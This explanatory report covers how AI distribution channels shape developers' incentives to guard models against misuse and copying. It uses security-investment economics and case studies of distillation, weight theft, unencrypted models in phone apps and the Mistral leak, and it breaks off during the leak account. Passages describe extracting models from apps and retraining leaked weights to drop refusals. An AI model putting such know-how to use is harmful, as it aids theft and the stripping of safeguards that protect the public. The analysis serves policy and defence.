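# How distribution channels shape AI developers' incentives to prevent misuse and copying of their models

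## The ways AI models are sold and the two kinds of safeguard

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models. A distribution channel is the route by which a model, or access to it, reaches users. A developer has four main channels. It can hand over the model itself, sell access from its own servers, sell access through a cloud company, or offer a product in an app store or on a model-sharing site. The channel determines which company, if any, stands between the model and someone who wants to misuse or copy it.

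Much of this depends on where the model's weights are kept. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it without the developer. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control how you interact with the helper, he says, and others let you take it home.

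Suppose a user asks a model to write an email that looks as if it came from a bank. The user may be a fraudster, or may train bank staff to recognise fraud. Both could word the request the same way, so a company that wants to tell them apart also needs to know something about the user.

### Handing over the weights

Developers hand over weights in several ways. *A Framework for Understanding and Evaluating AI Commercialization Strategies*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research group, describes paid licences, under which the developer keeps ownership and lets another firm use the model for a fixed sum or royalties. The customer may then run the model on its own machines. An app maker may instead include a small model in a phone app, as some makers of camera filters do. The developer may also let anyone download the weights for free, which makes the model open-weight.

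In all these cases, the request for the bank email stays on the machine that runs the model, so only that machine's owner can see or block it. The model may still refuse, because developers can train refusals into the weights, but a user who holds the weights can retrain the model until it complies.

Withdrawing the product is hard too. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) discusses software that runs only with a valid key, which the developer can let expire. Shevlane expects such keys to be less secure than control over a server, and they don't let the developer see what users do. He also describes how Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. This failed because users could find substitutes for that code online.

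### Hosted access from the developer

With hosted access, the weights stay on a server, and the user reaches the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The user signs in to the developer's service, and the request for the bank email arrives at the developer's machines. The developer can run it through a filter, refuse it, store it for later review or close the account. The developer also bills the user and can change or retire the model for everyone at once.

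Customers pay either a metered price, which depends on how much they use a model, or a flat fee, which does not. Developers usually measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. Subscriptions to the most advanced versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can cost up to $200 a month per user, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report. Some models are sold both ways. Google Cloud, for example, charges for Claude by the amount used or, for customers who reserve capacity in advance, a fixed fee.

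Shevlane called the reasoning behind this channel "structured access". In 2022, AI researchers were mostly debating which code and weights to publish. He argued that a model is both information and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information to itself. Information about a dual-use technology, he argued, has no "sweet spot" at which users know enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Keeping the model on its own server gives the developer finer control. His main example was GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could also watch for violations and change its rules later.

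Users often reach a model through a business customer, a firm that builds its own product on the model. If the bank email comes from a user of that firm's writing app, the developer receives the text of the request but may know only which firm sent it, while the firm has the user's name.

### Cloud resale

A cloud company rents out computing over the internet. In cloud resale, it also sells access to a developer's model, bills the customer and keeps a share of the sale price as commission. The user who wants the bank email signs in with a cloud account. The next step depends on whether the cloud company or the developer runs the model.

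Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many developers through its Amazon Bedrock service and runs them itself. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers the model, and AWS copies the software into Bedrock team accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. Only AWS receives the request for the bank email, and it may ask the customer for an explanation or suspend the customer's access.

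AWS monitors the use of some models more closely than others. It keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, according to the European cloud edition of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

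AWS now reviews Bedrock customers' content itself, but this arrangement is new. In June 2026, customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to share their prompts with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's whole value lay in being a neutral place between companies and model developers (InfoQ, 2026). AWS has since stopped passing customers' content to developers.

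Google Cloud handles this differently. It sells Claude in two versions, one run by Google and one run by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google bills customers for the version it runs, sets the usage limits and decides when to retire a model. Still, Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for other developers' most advanced models, and automated tools from both Google and the developers search those logs for abuse. Customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud must agree to share this data with Anthropic.

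When the developer runs the model, the cloud company mainly handles access and billing. On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service from Bedrock, AWS checks the login and collects the payment, while Anthropic operates the model and applies its own usage policy. The customer pays the same price as when buying directly from Anthropic. Microsoft sells Claude on similar terms through its Foundry service. Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Microsoft's computers, and reviews whatever its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft holds the identity and billing records and may pass contact details on to Anthropic. Microsoft's own staff analyse prompts for abuse on the models that Microsoft sells as its own service, including OpenAI's.

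### Marketplaces

A marketplace, such as Apple's or Google's app store, lists products from many sellers and sets rules for them. The store's operator knows the buyer's account, usually takes the payment and keeps a commission, and can remove an app that breaks the rules. But the operator does not see the request for the bank email. The phone sends that request to the app maker's servers, which pass it on to whoever runs the model. If the model is inside the app, the request stays on the phone.

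Model-sharing sites offer the models themselves for download. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts over 2 million models and 1.5 million small apps. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, an author can "gate" a model so that users must log in and share a username and email address to get it. The author can also approve users one by one or block them later. Any payment happens outside the site. Once a user has downloaded the weights, their requests to the model stay on their own machine, as they do whenever a developer hands over the weights.

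People use Hugging Face's small apps, called Spaces, in a web browser without downloading a model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, the product of a 2024 workshop, points out that a site which runs models for its visitors can monitor their use much as an app maker can. But the site may not use that ability well. In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior minority-party member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face about a test, first reported by *WIRED*, in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a clothed woman in a photograph.

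Hugging Face says it removes models that break its rules, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. But removing a model does not delete the copies users have already downloaded. In May 2025 Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users downloaded the models before they disappeared and uploaded them to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* documented.

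### Who controls what

| Channel | Holds the weights | Knows the user | Can see or block a request | Bills | Can withdraw the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under paid licence | Customer and developer | Customer; the developer knows only the customer | Customer | Developer | Developer can end the licence, but copies may remain |
| Weights inside an app | Anyone with the app | App maker or store, if there is an account | Nobody outside the device | App maker or store | App maker or store, for new downloads |
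| Free download | Anyone | Often nobody | Whoever runs the model | Nobody | Nobody, once copies exist |
| Hosted access from the developer | Developer | Developer, or its business customer | Developer, and any business customer | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud resale, run by the cloud company | Cloud company and developer | Cloud company | Cloud company; on Google Cloud the developer too, for some models | Cloud company | Cloud company; the developer through its contract |
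| Cloud resale, run by the developer | Developer, sometimes on the cloud company's machines | Cloud company, which may share details | Developer | Cloud company | Either |
| App store, with the model on a server | Developer or its host | Store and app maker | App maker and whoever runs the model | Usually the store | Store or app maker |
| Model-sharing site | Site and everyone who downloads | Site, and the author if the model is gated | Site, for apps it runs; otherwise the user | Author, outside the site | Site or author can delist, but copies remain |

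One developer often appears in several rows. Anthropic sells Claude directly, through AWS in two forms, through Google Cloud in two forms and through Microsoft. *Build AI agents that scale*, an AWS guide for start-ups, compares three routes to the same Claude models, starting with who operates them. OpenAI sells closed models from its own servers and through cloud companies, and has also released open-weight models. Comparing channels can therefore be as informative as comparing companies. A developer may read a suspicious prompt that arrives through one channel and have no way of learning about an identical prompt in another.

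### Safeguards against misuse and against copying

An anti-misuse safeguard makes a model harder to use for harm. Examples include refusal training, filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring for suspicious patterns across an account. Different companies can apply different safeguards. In Partnership on AI's example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, the developer can screen the training data, a model-sharing site can take down models built to make them, and an app maker can add detection and a way for users to report abuse.

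An anti-copying safeguard makes a model harder to steal, pass on or imitate. A developer can limit how many requests each customer sends or encrypt the weights. Shevlane also describes models that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key.

A watermark, by contrast, helps to prove copying after the fact. In *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) define it as a hidden mark that identifies a model's owner. In one common design, the owner trains the model to give odd, prearranged answers to a secret set of inputs. If a rival's service gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of copying. They use "fingerprint" for a mark that differs for each recipient, so that the owner can trace who leaked a copy. They call this a weak form of protection, because the owner must already suspect the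 copy and have some way to query it. Most of the schemes they reviewed were for image classifiers, so their findings may not fully apply to large language models.

Developers can also watermark a model's output so that people can recognise a text or picture as AI-made. This mainly guards against misuse, though a developer may also use the watermark to detect a rival that trains on the output. If an open-weight model's watermark is added in a separate step, users can easily avoid it by running the model without that step.

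Identity checks help prevent both misuse and copying, because they make it harder for a known fraudster to return and for a competitor to open thousands of accounts and collect answers in bulk. But the checks are less effective when accounts can't be reliably linked to the people using them. LB.ua reports that underground sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, and that some promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account.

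The two kinds of safeguard also depend on each other. Shevlane argues that rules on use hold only as long as users cannot make their own version of the model without them. The safeguards differ in whom they protect. If the bank email succeeds, it harms someone who may never have dealt with the developer, whereas the developer loses sales if a competitor copies the model. These harms can overlap, because a fraud can also damage the developer's reputation and a copy without refusals can harm the public.

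### Distillation and weight theft

One form of copying is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distillation without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed campaigns of more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories, and CyberScoop reported that US security agencies later described these campaigns in a joint advisory. The copier sends requests as a customer would and ends up with a new model that imitates some of the original's abilities.

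An attacker who steals a model's weights has the same model as the developer, can run it anywhere and can retrain it to drop its refusals. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tries to smuggle the weights out of a data centre.

Defences against distillation and defences against theft of the weights hardly overlap. Limits on bulk use slow distillation but do not stop an intruder in the data centre, and strong security around the weights does not stop a customer from saving the model's answers. Cloud resale can add both places where the weights are kept and places where a copier can buy answers. When the weights are free to download, nobody needs to steal them, but the developer may still object to distillation. ICLE notes that the licence for Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, forbids using the model to improve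 competing language models.

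## How a developer decides how much to spend on safeguards

A developer that cares only about profit will pay for a safeguard if it expects the safeguard to save more than it costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the filters that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Whether a safeguard saves more than it costs depends on the distribution channel, which affects how much of each sale the developer keeps, how well the safeguard works and who suffers when it fails.

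### Gordon and Loeb's model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models a similar decision about how much a firm should spend to protect information such as a customer list. Without added protection, the firm's expected loss is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one and the probability that the attempt succeeds. Spending on security lowers the probability of success, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and no amount brings it to zero. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

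*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, shows this with a fictional maker of household appliances that decides on its security spending $1m at a time. A breach of one of its databases would cost $100m and has a 20 percent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20m. The first $1m halves that chance and saves $10m. The second saves about $3.3m, the third about $1.7m and the fourth exactly $1m. A fifth would save less than it costs, so the firm stops at $4m, even though it still expects to lose $4m from a breach.

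Two of Gordon and Loeb's conclusions about security spending also matter for AI developers. If even the first dollar spent on security prevents less than a dollar of expected losses, the best amount to spend is zero. And a firm should not always spend the most on protecting the information that is easiest to breach. In their example, a firm is trying to sell one of its divisions, and so many people know about the sale that keeping it secret may cost more than it is worth.

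They also found that, for two broad families of formulas, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss. This ceiling assumes, among other things, that the firm faces no new fixed costs. Mathematicians have since extended the result to many more formulas, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*. Other researchers have found cases where it fails.

### Spending against copying

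The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that wants to protect its model from copying. The numbers in the example below are hypothetical.

Let R be the developer's yearly revenue from the model, in millions of dollars, and L the share of that revenue it would lose to copying if it did nothing. The developer spends x on anti-copying safeguards. If it sells through a cloud company or marketplace that keeps a commission t, it loses only the remaining part, 1 − t, of each dollar of lost sales. The developer wants to make this total as small as possible:

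x + (1 − t) · R · L · e^(−ax)

The first term is the cost of the safeguards, and the second is the developer's loss from copying after it has paid for them. The number e is about 2.718, and a measures how effectively each $1m of spending reduces the loss. Each extra $1m removes about 39 percent of the remaining loss when a is 0.5 and about 10 percent when a is 0.1.

The next dollar saves a times the remaining loss. The developer should therefore stop when its remaining loss has fallen to 1/a, which is $2m if a is 0.5 and $10m if a is 0.1. Solving for x gives the best amount to spend:

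x = (1/a) · ln(a(1 − t)RL)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a(1 − t)RL is 1 or less, the developer's loss is already at most 1/a, so it should spend nothing.

This exponential formula is close to one that Gordon and Loeb mention in a footnote, in which each dollar has less effect as the information becomes easier to breach, and no effect once a breach is certain. A low value of a in the illustration describes a similar situation, such as that of a developer that has handed its weights to customers and can no longer see what they do with them.

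One hypothetical developer has $100m in revenue and would lose 20 percent of it, or $20m, to copying if it had no safeguards. It sells hosted access from its own servers, where it can limit bulk use and close accounts, so a is 0.5. It should spend $4.6m on safeguards, which would cut the loss to $2m. The table compares this developer with others.

| Case | Revenue (R) | Effect of each $1m (a) | Commission (t) | Best spending | Revenue still lost |
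|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, sold directly | $100m | 0.5 | 0 | $4.6m | $2.0m (2%) |
| Hosted access, 16% commission | $100m | 0.5 | 16% | $4.3m | $2.4m (2.4%) |
| Hosted access, 35% commission | $100m | 0.5 | 35% | $3.7m | $3.1m (3.1%) |
| Licensed weights | $100m | 0.1 | 0 | $6.9m | $10.0m (10%) |
| Hosted access, smaller seller | $40m | 0.5 | 0 | $2.8m | $2.0m (5%) |
| Licensed weights, smaller seller | $40m | 0.1 | 0 | Nothing | $8.0m (20%) |

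A commission weakens the incentive because the developer pays for the whole safeguard but keeps only part of the revenue the safeguard saves. At a 35 percent commission, the developer would lose $13m without safeguards, and it stops spending once they have cut that loss to $2m. The cloud company or marketplace is then still losing about $1.1m in commission, which the developer has no reason to count. A 35 percent commission is on the high side. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimated that cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's 2025 sales through them. At that rate, the best amount for the developer to spend is only about 7 percent lower than for direct sales.

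The licensor's safeguards achieve much less per dollar. It spends 50 percent more than the developer that sells hosted access directly, but loses five times as much revenue to copying. A developer's security budget therefore does not show how well it is protected.

The best amount to spend first rises and then falls as safeguards get less effective. With $20m at risk, it peaks at about $7.4m, when a is about 0.14. That is 37 percent of the loss, the same ceiling that Gordon and Loeb found. Below that value of a, safeguards are so weak that the developer spends less on them, and at 0.05 it spends nothing. A small budget can therefore mean either that safeguards work very well or that they hardly work.

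Whether a developer spends on safeguards also depends on its revenue. A developer that sells hosted access directly starts to spend once its revenue passes $10m, because it would then lose more than $2m to copying. A licensor starts only at $50m, and below that it does better to accept the loss of a fifth of its sales.

Fixed costs would widen this gap. With $100m in revenue, safeguards leave the hosted seller $13.4m better off and the licensor only $3.1m. If each first had to pay $4m to set up a security team, only the hosted seller would do so.

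### Spending against misuse

Copying reduces the developer's own sales, but when the developer spends too little on filters to prevent misuse, most of the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, which is a harm or benefit to someone other than the party whose decision causes it.

Let H be the total harm from misuse if the developer does nothing, and k the share of that harm that the developer itself bears. It may lose customers or have to pay damages, for example. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it could be sued over harm that its models cause. Liability rules can raise k. If the developer spends y on anti-misuse safeguards, and b measures what each $1m achieves, the developer wants to make this total as small as possible:

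y + k · H · e^(−by)

The best amount to spend is (1/b) · ln(bkH), or zero if bkH is 1 or less. This is the same formula as for copying, but with the developer's share of the harm in place of its lost revenue.

Suppose that misuse would do $100m of harm and that b is 0.5. If the developer bears 10 percent of the harm, it faces a $10m loss and should spend $3.2m on safeguards to cut that loss to $2m. The safeguards reduce everyone else's losses by the same proportion, so total harm falls from $100m to $20m. If the developer bears only 2 percent, its loss without safeguards is $2m. The first dollar it spent would save it only one dollar, so it spends nothing and the full $100m of harm occurs.

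If the developer had to bear all of the harm, it would spend $7.8m and the harm would fall to $2m. This amount is also the best for everyone taken together, because the developer would be weighing all of the harm against all of the cost. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm (k = 0.1) spends less than half as much.

A developer can underinvest in safeguards without being careless or badly informed. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) similarly warned that externalities may lead private firms to rationally underinvest in computer security. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe AI risk as a market failure, partly because firms do not put a price on these outside costs. Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors later included externalities in the original model by adding the costs that a breach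 imposes on outsiders to the firm's own, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains.

Some of the outside harm falls on rival developers. Anthropic warns in its filing that a serious safety incident at any leading AI developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose a developer bears 2 percent of the harm from misuse of its model, and its rivals together bear another 8 percent. They would spend $3.2m on that model's safeguards if they could act as one company, but the developer acting alone would spend nothing.

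The channel can change b as well as k. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors its checks on customers differ between channels, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a developer that bears 10 percent of the harm no longer gains from safeguards, so it spends nothing, like the developer that bears 2 percent. At this lower b, k would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.14 for the developer to spend $3.2m, and the harm would still fall only from $100m to about $73m.

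### When one tool serves both aims

So far, the developer has bought separate safeguards against copying and misuse, but some tools, such as identity checks, help with both. Gordon and Loeb left such shared safeguards out of their model. They note that fire protection, for example, guards a firm's desks and staff as well as its information, and that their model does not show how to divide the cost.

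The illustration can handle it if the two losses are added together. For a tool that works equally well against both, the developer wants to make this total as small as possible:

x + ((1 − t) · R · L + k · H) · e^(−ax)

The developer in the earlier example sells hosted access directly, has $100m in revenue and bears only 2 percent of the harm from misuse. With separate tools, it spends $4.6m against copying and nothing against misuse. With one tool for both, and a and b both 0.5, it spends $4.8m to cut its combined loss from $22m ($20m from copying and $2m from misuse) to $2m. Total harm from misuse falls by the same factor of eleven, from $100m to about $9m.

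Almost all of this protection against misuse is a by-product of the developer protecting its sales. A developer that bore none of the harm from misuse would still spend $4.6m on safeguards to protect its sales, and this would cut misuse by 90 percent. Concern about misuse adds only $0.2m to the spending.

A shared tool can also reduce the total budget. If the developer bears 10 percent of the harm, separate tools cost it $7.8m in all, while one shared tool costs $5.4m and leaves less copying and less misuse.

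However, the public's protection now depends on the developer's sales. A 35 percent commission lowers spending on the shared tool to $4.0m because the developer loses less money when its model is copied. The remaining harm from misuse rises from about $9m to about $13m, though the share of harm that the developer bears does not change. A seller with $40m in revenue and no commission spends $3.2m and leaves $20m of harm. A developer that earns nothing from its model stands to lose only its $2m share of the harm, and spends nothing.

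The result also depends on how well the tool works against misuse. Limits on bulk use slow down a copier who needs millions of answers, but a fraudster may need only a few emails. Similarly, a watermark that helps prove copying does not stop a fraudulent email. If a stays at 0.5 and b is 0.1, the developer spends $4.9m and harm from misuse falls by only about 39 percent.

### What the illustration leaves out

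The illustration assumes that prices stay the same. Gordon and Loeb made a similar simplification. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, observes that they gained their insights by separating information from the rest of the firm's activity. A real developer could respond to a cheap copy by lowering its own price, which would reduce its revenue but also make copying less profitable. It could also raise its price to pass some of a commission on to customers. Its revenue would then change along with its spending on safeguards.

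The formulas also treat spending on safeguards as a lump sum, but a filter costs more as customers send more requests, so the illustration is unreliable for large companies. In the formula, each $1m removes the same proportion of the loss whatever the company's size, so raising revenue from $100m to $1bn only doubles the best amount to spend, from $4.6m to $9.2m. But a company with ten times the traffic would probably have to pay about ten times as much to filter it.

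Safeguards can also reduce revenue by refusing legitimate requests. A filter that blocks requests for fraudulent bank emails will also block some from banks that want them for staff training, and some of those customers will leave. Gordon and Loeb gave the extreme example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, whose information is perfectly safe but unusable. Tsoy's (2026) model of developers and business customers, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, includes a formula identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's, but it assumes that extra safety spending never makes the AI model less useful.

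If every $1m of safeguards also drove away $1m of legitimate sales, the developer selling hosted access would stop when the last $1m saved $2m. It would spend $3.2m instead of $4.6m, and lose $4m to copying instead of $2m. False refusals reduce spending on misuse safeguards by a larger proportion, because those safeguards save the developer less. A developer that bears 10 percent of the harm would spend $1.8m instead of $3.2m, and the remaining harm would double to $40m.

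Attackers also adapt to safeguards. A copier who loses one account can open another or buy access through a different channel, but Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm cannot change how likely an attack is. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns that people may get around its safeguards or that the safeguards may become outdated. If attackers learned to evade a safeguard so that *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the developer selling hosted access would spend $6.4m instead of $4.6m and lose twice as much revenue.

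Attackers may also move to another target, a possibility that Farrow and Szanton (2016) added to Gordon and Loeb's model in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*. If a fraudster moves from one developer's model to a rival's, the first developer saves money, but the public may be no safer. Spending to prevent misuse would then be worth more to the developer than to everyone else. If the fraudster instead moves to another of the same developer's channels, even the developer gains little.

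Very large losses need separate treatment. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm cares only about its average loss, so that a sure loss of $1m is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing $100m. They thought this reasonable for ordinary breaches but not for catastrophes, which they did not intend their model to cover. The illustration has the same limit, so it fits bank fraud much better than biological weapons.

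Some developers may also care about harm for its own sake. Amodei writes that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons reduce its profit margins, and that the company keeps them because it feels this is "the right thing to do". Raising k adds this motive to the illustration. A developer that bears 2 percent of the harm, but counts another 8 percent as if it were its own, spends $3.2m instead of nothing. This spending still puts it at a cost disadvantage against a rival that cares only about profit. Amodei worries that other companies may remove their filters to save money, and he does not think any single company can solve this problem.

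## Licensing or releasing the model itself

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, points out that developers who hand over a model's weights can no longer rely on monitoring, filters or bans on individual users. They also can't update a copy on someone else's machine. If researchers find a new way to get harmful answers out of the model, the developer can offer a corrected version, but customers can keep running the old one. A customer's copy also keeps working after the developer ends the contract.

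Copying a file costs almost nothing, so one leak can supply everyone willing to use a stolen model. Suppose each customer independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year. A developer with 5 customers then has about a 10 percent chance of a leak that year, and one with 50 customers has about a 64 percent chance. To bring the larger developer's risk down to 10 percent, each customer's chance would have to fall to about 0.2 percent.

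A leak can end the market for a model, depending on who the customers are. A rival that runs the stolen copy has no training costs to recover, so it can charge little more than the cost of computing. The developer must then match that price or lose every customer who doesn't care where the model came from. Banks and hospitals would probably refuse a stolen model at any price, because they can be sued and have reputations to protect. They are also the customers best able to prevent a leak, but the developer bears most of the loss if they don't.

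### One-off fees and royalties

A developer has a reason to prevent copying for as long as it expects more money from the model. Suppose ten customers will each use a model for four years and pay either $4m upfront or a royalty of $1m a year. Without safeguards, someone will leak the weights at the end of the first year, and nobody will pay after that. The table applies the formula for spending against copying to the money the developer would lose in each case.

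| Payment | Revenue lost in a leak | Effect of each $1m (a) | Best spending | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fee, no later buyers | Nothing | 0.1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| One-off fee, six later buyers | $24m | 0.1 | $8.8m | $10m |
| Royalty, no later buyers | $30m | 0.1 | $11.0m | $10m |
| Royalty, with devices checked online | $30m | 0.2 | $9.0m | $5m |

A one-off fee removes the developer's incentive to spend on safeguards only when there are no more buyers to find. A royalty preserves the incentive even without new buyers, but the incentive shrinks as the licence runs out. At the start of the fourth year, the developer in the third row has only $10m left to collect and no longer gains from spending on safeguards.

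A royalty also gives the developer a reason to count users, which is itself a safeguard. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun et al., 2020) looked at how suppliers of face-recognition models charged app makers. The supplier Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices, so it could not tell how many devices used the model, or which ones. Under an online licence, each device had to check in with the supplier before using the model. An online licence for a model that locates facial features cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices.

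How a customer pays also affects how well it guards the model. An app maker with an offline licence loses nothing directly if another firm copies its licence key, but one that has paid for 10,000 devices loses part of its allowance. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of several apps sharing one licence, including one licence used in 12 apps, and thought many of these uses were probably illegal.

However, the customers with the most users have the most to gain from the offline licence. The online price works out at $1 a device, so if the two products are roughly comparable, a customer whose app is on more than 50,000 phones would pay less for the cheapest offline licence. The supplier would then know least about its most widely used copies.

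Neither a one-off fee nor a per-device royalty gives the developer much reason to prevent misuse. With a royalty, the developer even earns money from harmful use, because it is paid for a fraudster's phone like any other device. But a royalty gives a slightly stronger incentive than a one-off fee, because the developer loses future payments if a scandal leads customers to drop the model. Online checks also let the developer refuse a device or end a customer's access, unless the customer has removed the check.

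### Protections for weights in a customer's hands

Contracts are the cheapest protection. The French developer Mistral publishes weights under terms that vary by model. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B come with a licence that allows commercial use, changes and redistribution, according to *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025), but firms need a separate agreement to use Codestral-22B commercially. A contract works only on customers that have something to lose, and only if the developer finds out about a breach. Lederer and colleagues note that the burden of proof generally falls on the owner. People who download a leaked copy have not signed the contract.

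Encryption scrambles the stored weights so that a stolen file is useless without the key. It costs little, but a device the customer controls must decrypt the model to run it. Some developers also obscure the model's structure. Sun and colleagues found that this takes a lot of programming work and makes a model harder to understand, but doesn't stop anyone from reusing it.

Online checks make licence keys stronger, but they require a connection, a drawback when customers buy the product because it works offline. Sun and colleagues also found that app makers often shipped their keys unprotected inside the app. A key controls only the software around the model, so it offers no protection once someone has the decrypted weights.

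Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the device cannot read. If the device decrypts and runs the model only inside that area, the customer can use the model without seeing its weights. This also helps prevent misuse, because the customer can't retrain the model to drop its refusals. However, the customer can still ask the model for a fraudulent bank email without the developer knowing, or collect unlimited answers for distillation.

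This protection takes extra time and memory. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for running language models in the protected area of a phone, describes both kinds of overhead for a model with 8 billion parameters. A developer can reduce the overhead by protecting only selected parts of the model, but the remaining parts then run without protection. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a review of security for AI on phones, that existing defences are only partial and make apps slower or harder to deploy.

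Fingerprints help a developer trace a leak to a customer. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that rearranges or rescales a model's weights without changing its answers, so the developer can give each customer a slightly different file without retraining the model. Because all the copies behave identically, the developer needs the leaked file itself to identify the customer. A thief who keeps the file on a private server and sells only the answers may therefore escape notice. If the developer does trace the leak, contractual penalties can make the customer pay, which gives customers a reason to be careful.

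A watermark that changes a model's behaviour can be detected from its answers alone, but it can make the model less accurate. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a tool that adds such watermarks to models already inside phone apps. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when data similar to the model's training data was available, and by up to 12.8 points when it wasn't. These models were image classifiers, so the figures may differ for language models.

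*Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 190 papers and concluded that existing watermarks did not yet meet owners' needs. A good watermark must carry enough information, preserve the model's performance and survive attempts to remove it, and these aims conflict. The survey also covers methods that leave the model unchanged and compare its answers on borderline cases with a suspected copy's. These methods can show that a copy came from the model, but not which customer leaked it.

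### Models inside mobile apps

Phone apps give the best evidence of how firms protect models they have distributed. In 2020, Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They found 1,468 that ran a machine-learning model on the phone, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading identity cards. Of these, 602 (41 percent) did not encrypt their models.

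Encryption often failed too. The researchers tried a simple extraction method on some of the protected apps, got the model running in 29 cases, and recovered it in 18. The paper reports this as 66 percent, though 18 of 29 is 62 percent. Suppliers had sold the same models to many app makers, so those 18 models were used in 347 apps.

A thief avoids the licence fee of up to $200,000 a year, or the cost of building a similar model, which Sun and colleagues put at $772,040, almost all of it a year's salary for five engineers. They also estimated that a supplier would lose at least $10,000 for each customer that left. They did not measure any sales that a supplier had actually lost, so their figures are better evidence of why someone might steal a model than of what theft costs the supplier.

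Some owners had not considered the risk. The researchers contacted 12 companies whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One did not know that its model could leak, and another did not know what harm a leak could do. Two others knew about the problem but had no practical solution, and one of these was waiting for better hardware. The Gordon and Loeb model assumes that a firm knows its expected loss, so it can't explain why a company that has never considered the risk spends nothing on protection.

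Leaks also made misuse easier. In the 2020 sample, 872 apps used a model to check that a live person was in front of the camera, and more than 100 apps used models for banking or loans. A fraudster with a copy of such a model can study it to find ways to fool it. App makers shared these models, and one was in 81 apps. An app maker that left it unprotected put the other 80 apps at risk, but had no financial reason to consider them.

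*THEMIS*, the closest successor to this study, collected 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 that contained models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format. These apps held 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones. The tool recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models, while the 2020 method recovered 7.

This doesn't show that protection has worsened since 2020, because *THEMIS* counts models rather than apps and covers only one format and one store. In the 2020 sample, only 47 of the 866 protected apps came from Google Play and the other 819 came from the Chinese stores, so encryption may have been rare on Google Play all along.

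### The Mistral leak

In January 2024, Mistral lost control of a language model that it had given to a few selected customers. Around 28 January, an anonymous user posted the files on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's other models and came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on one benchmark.

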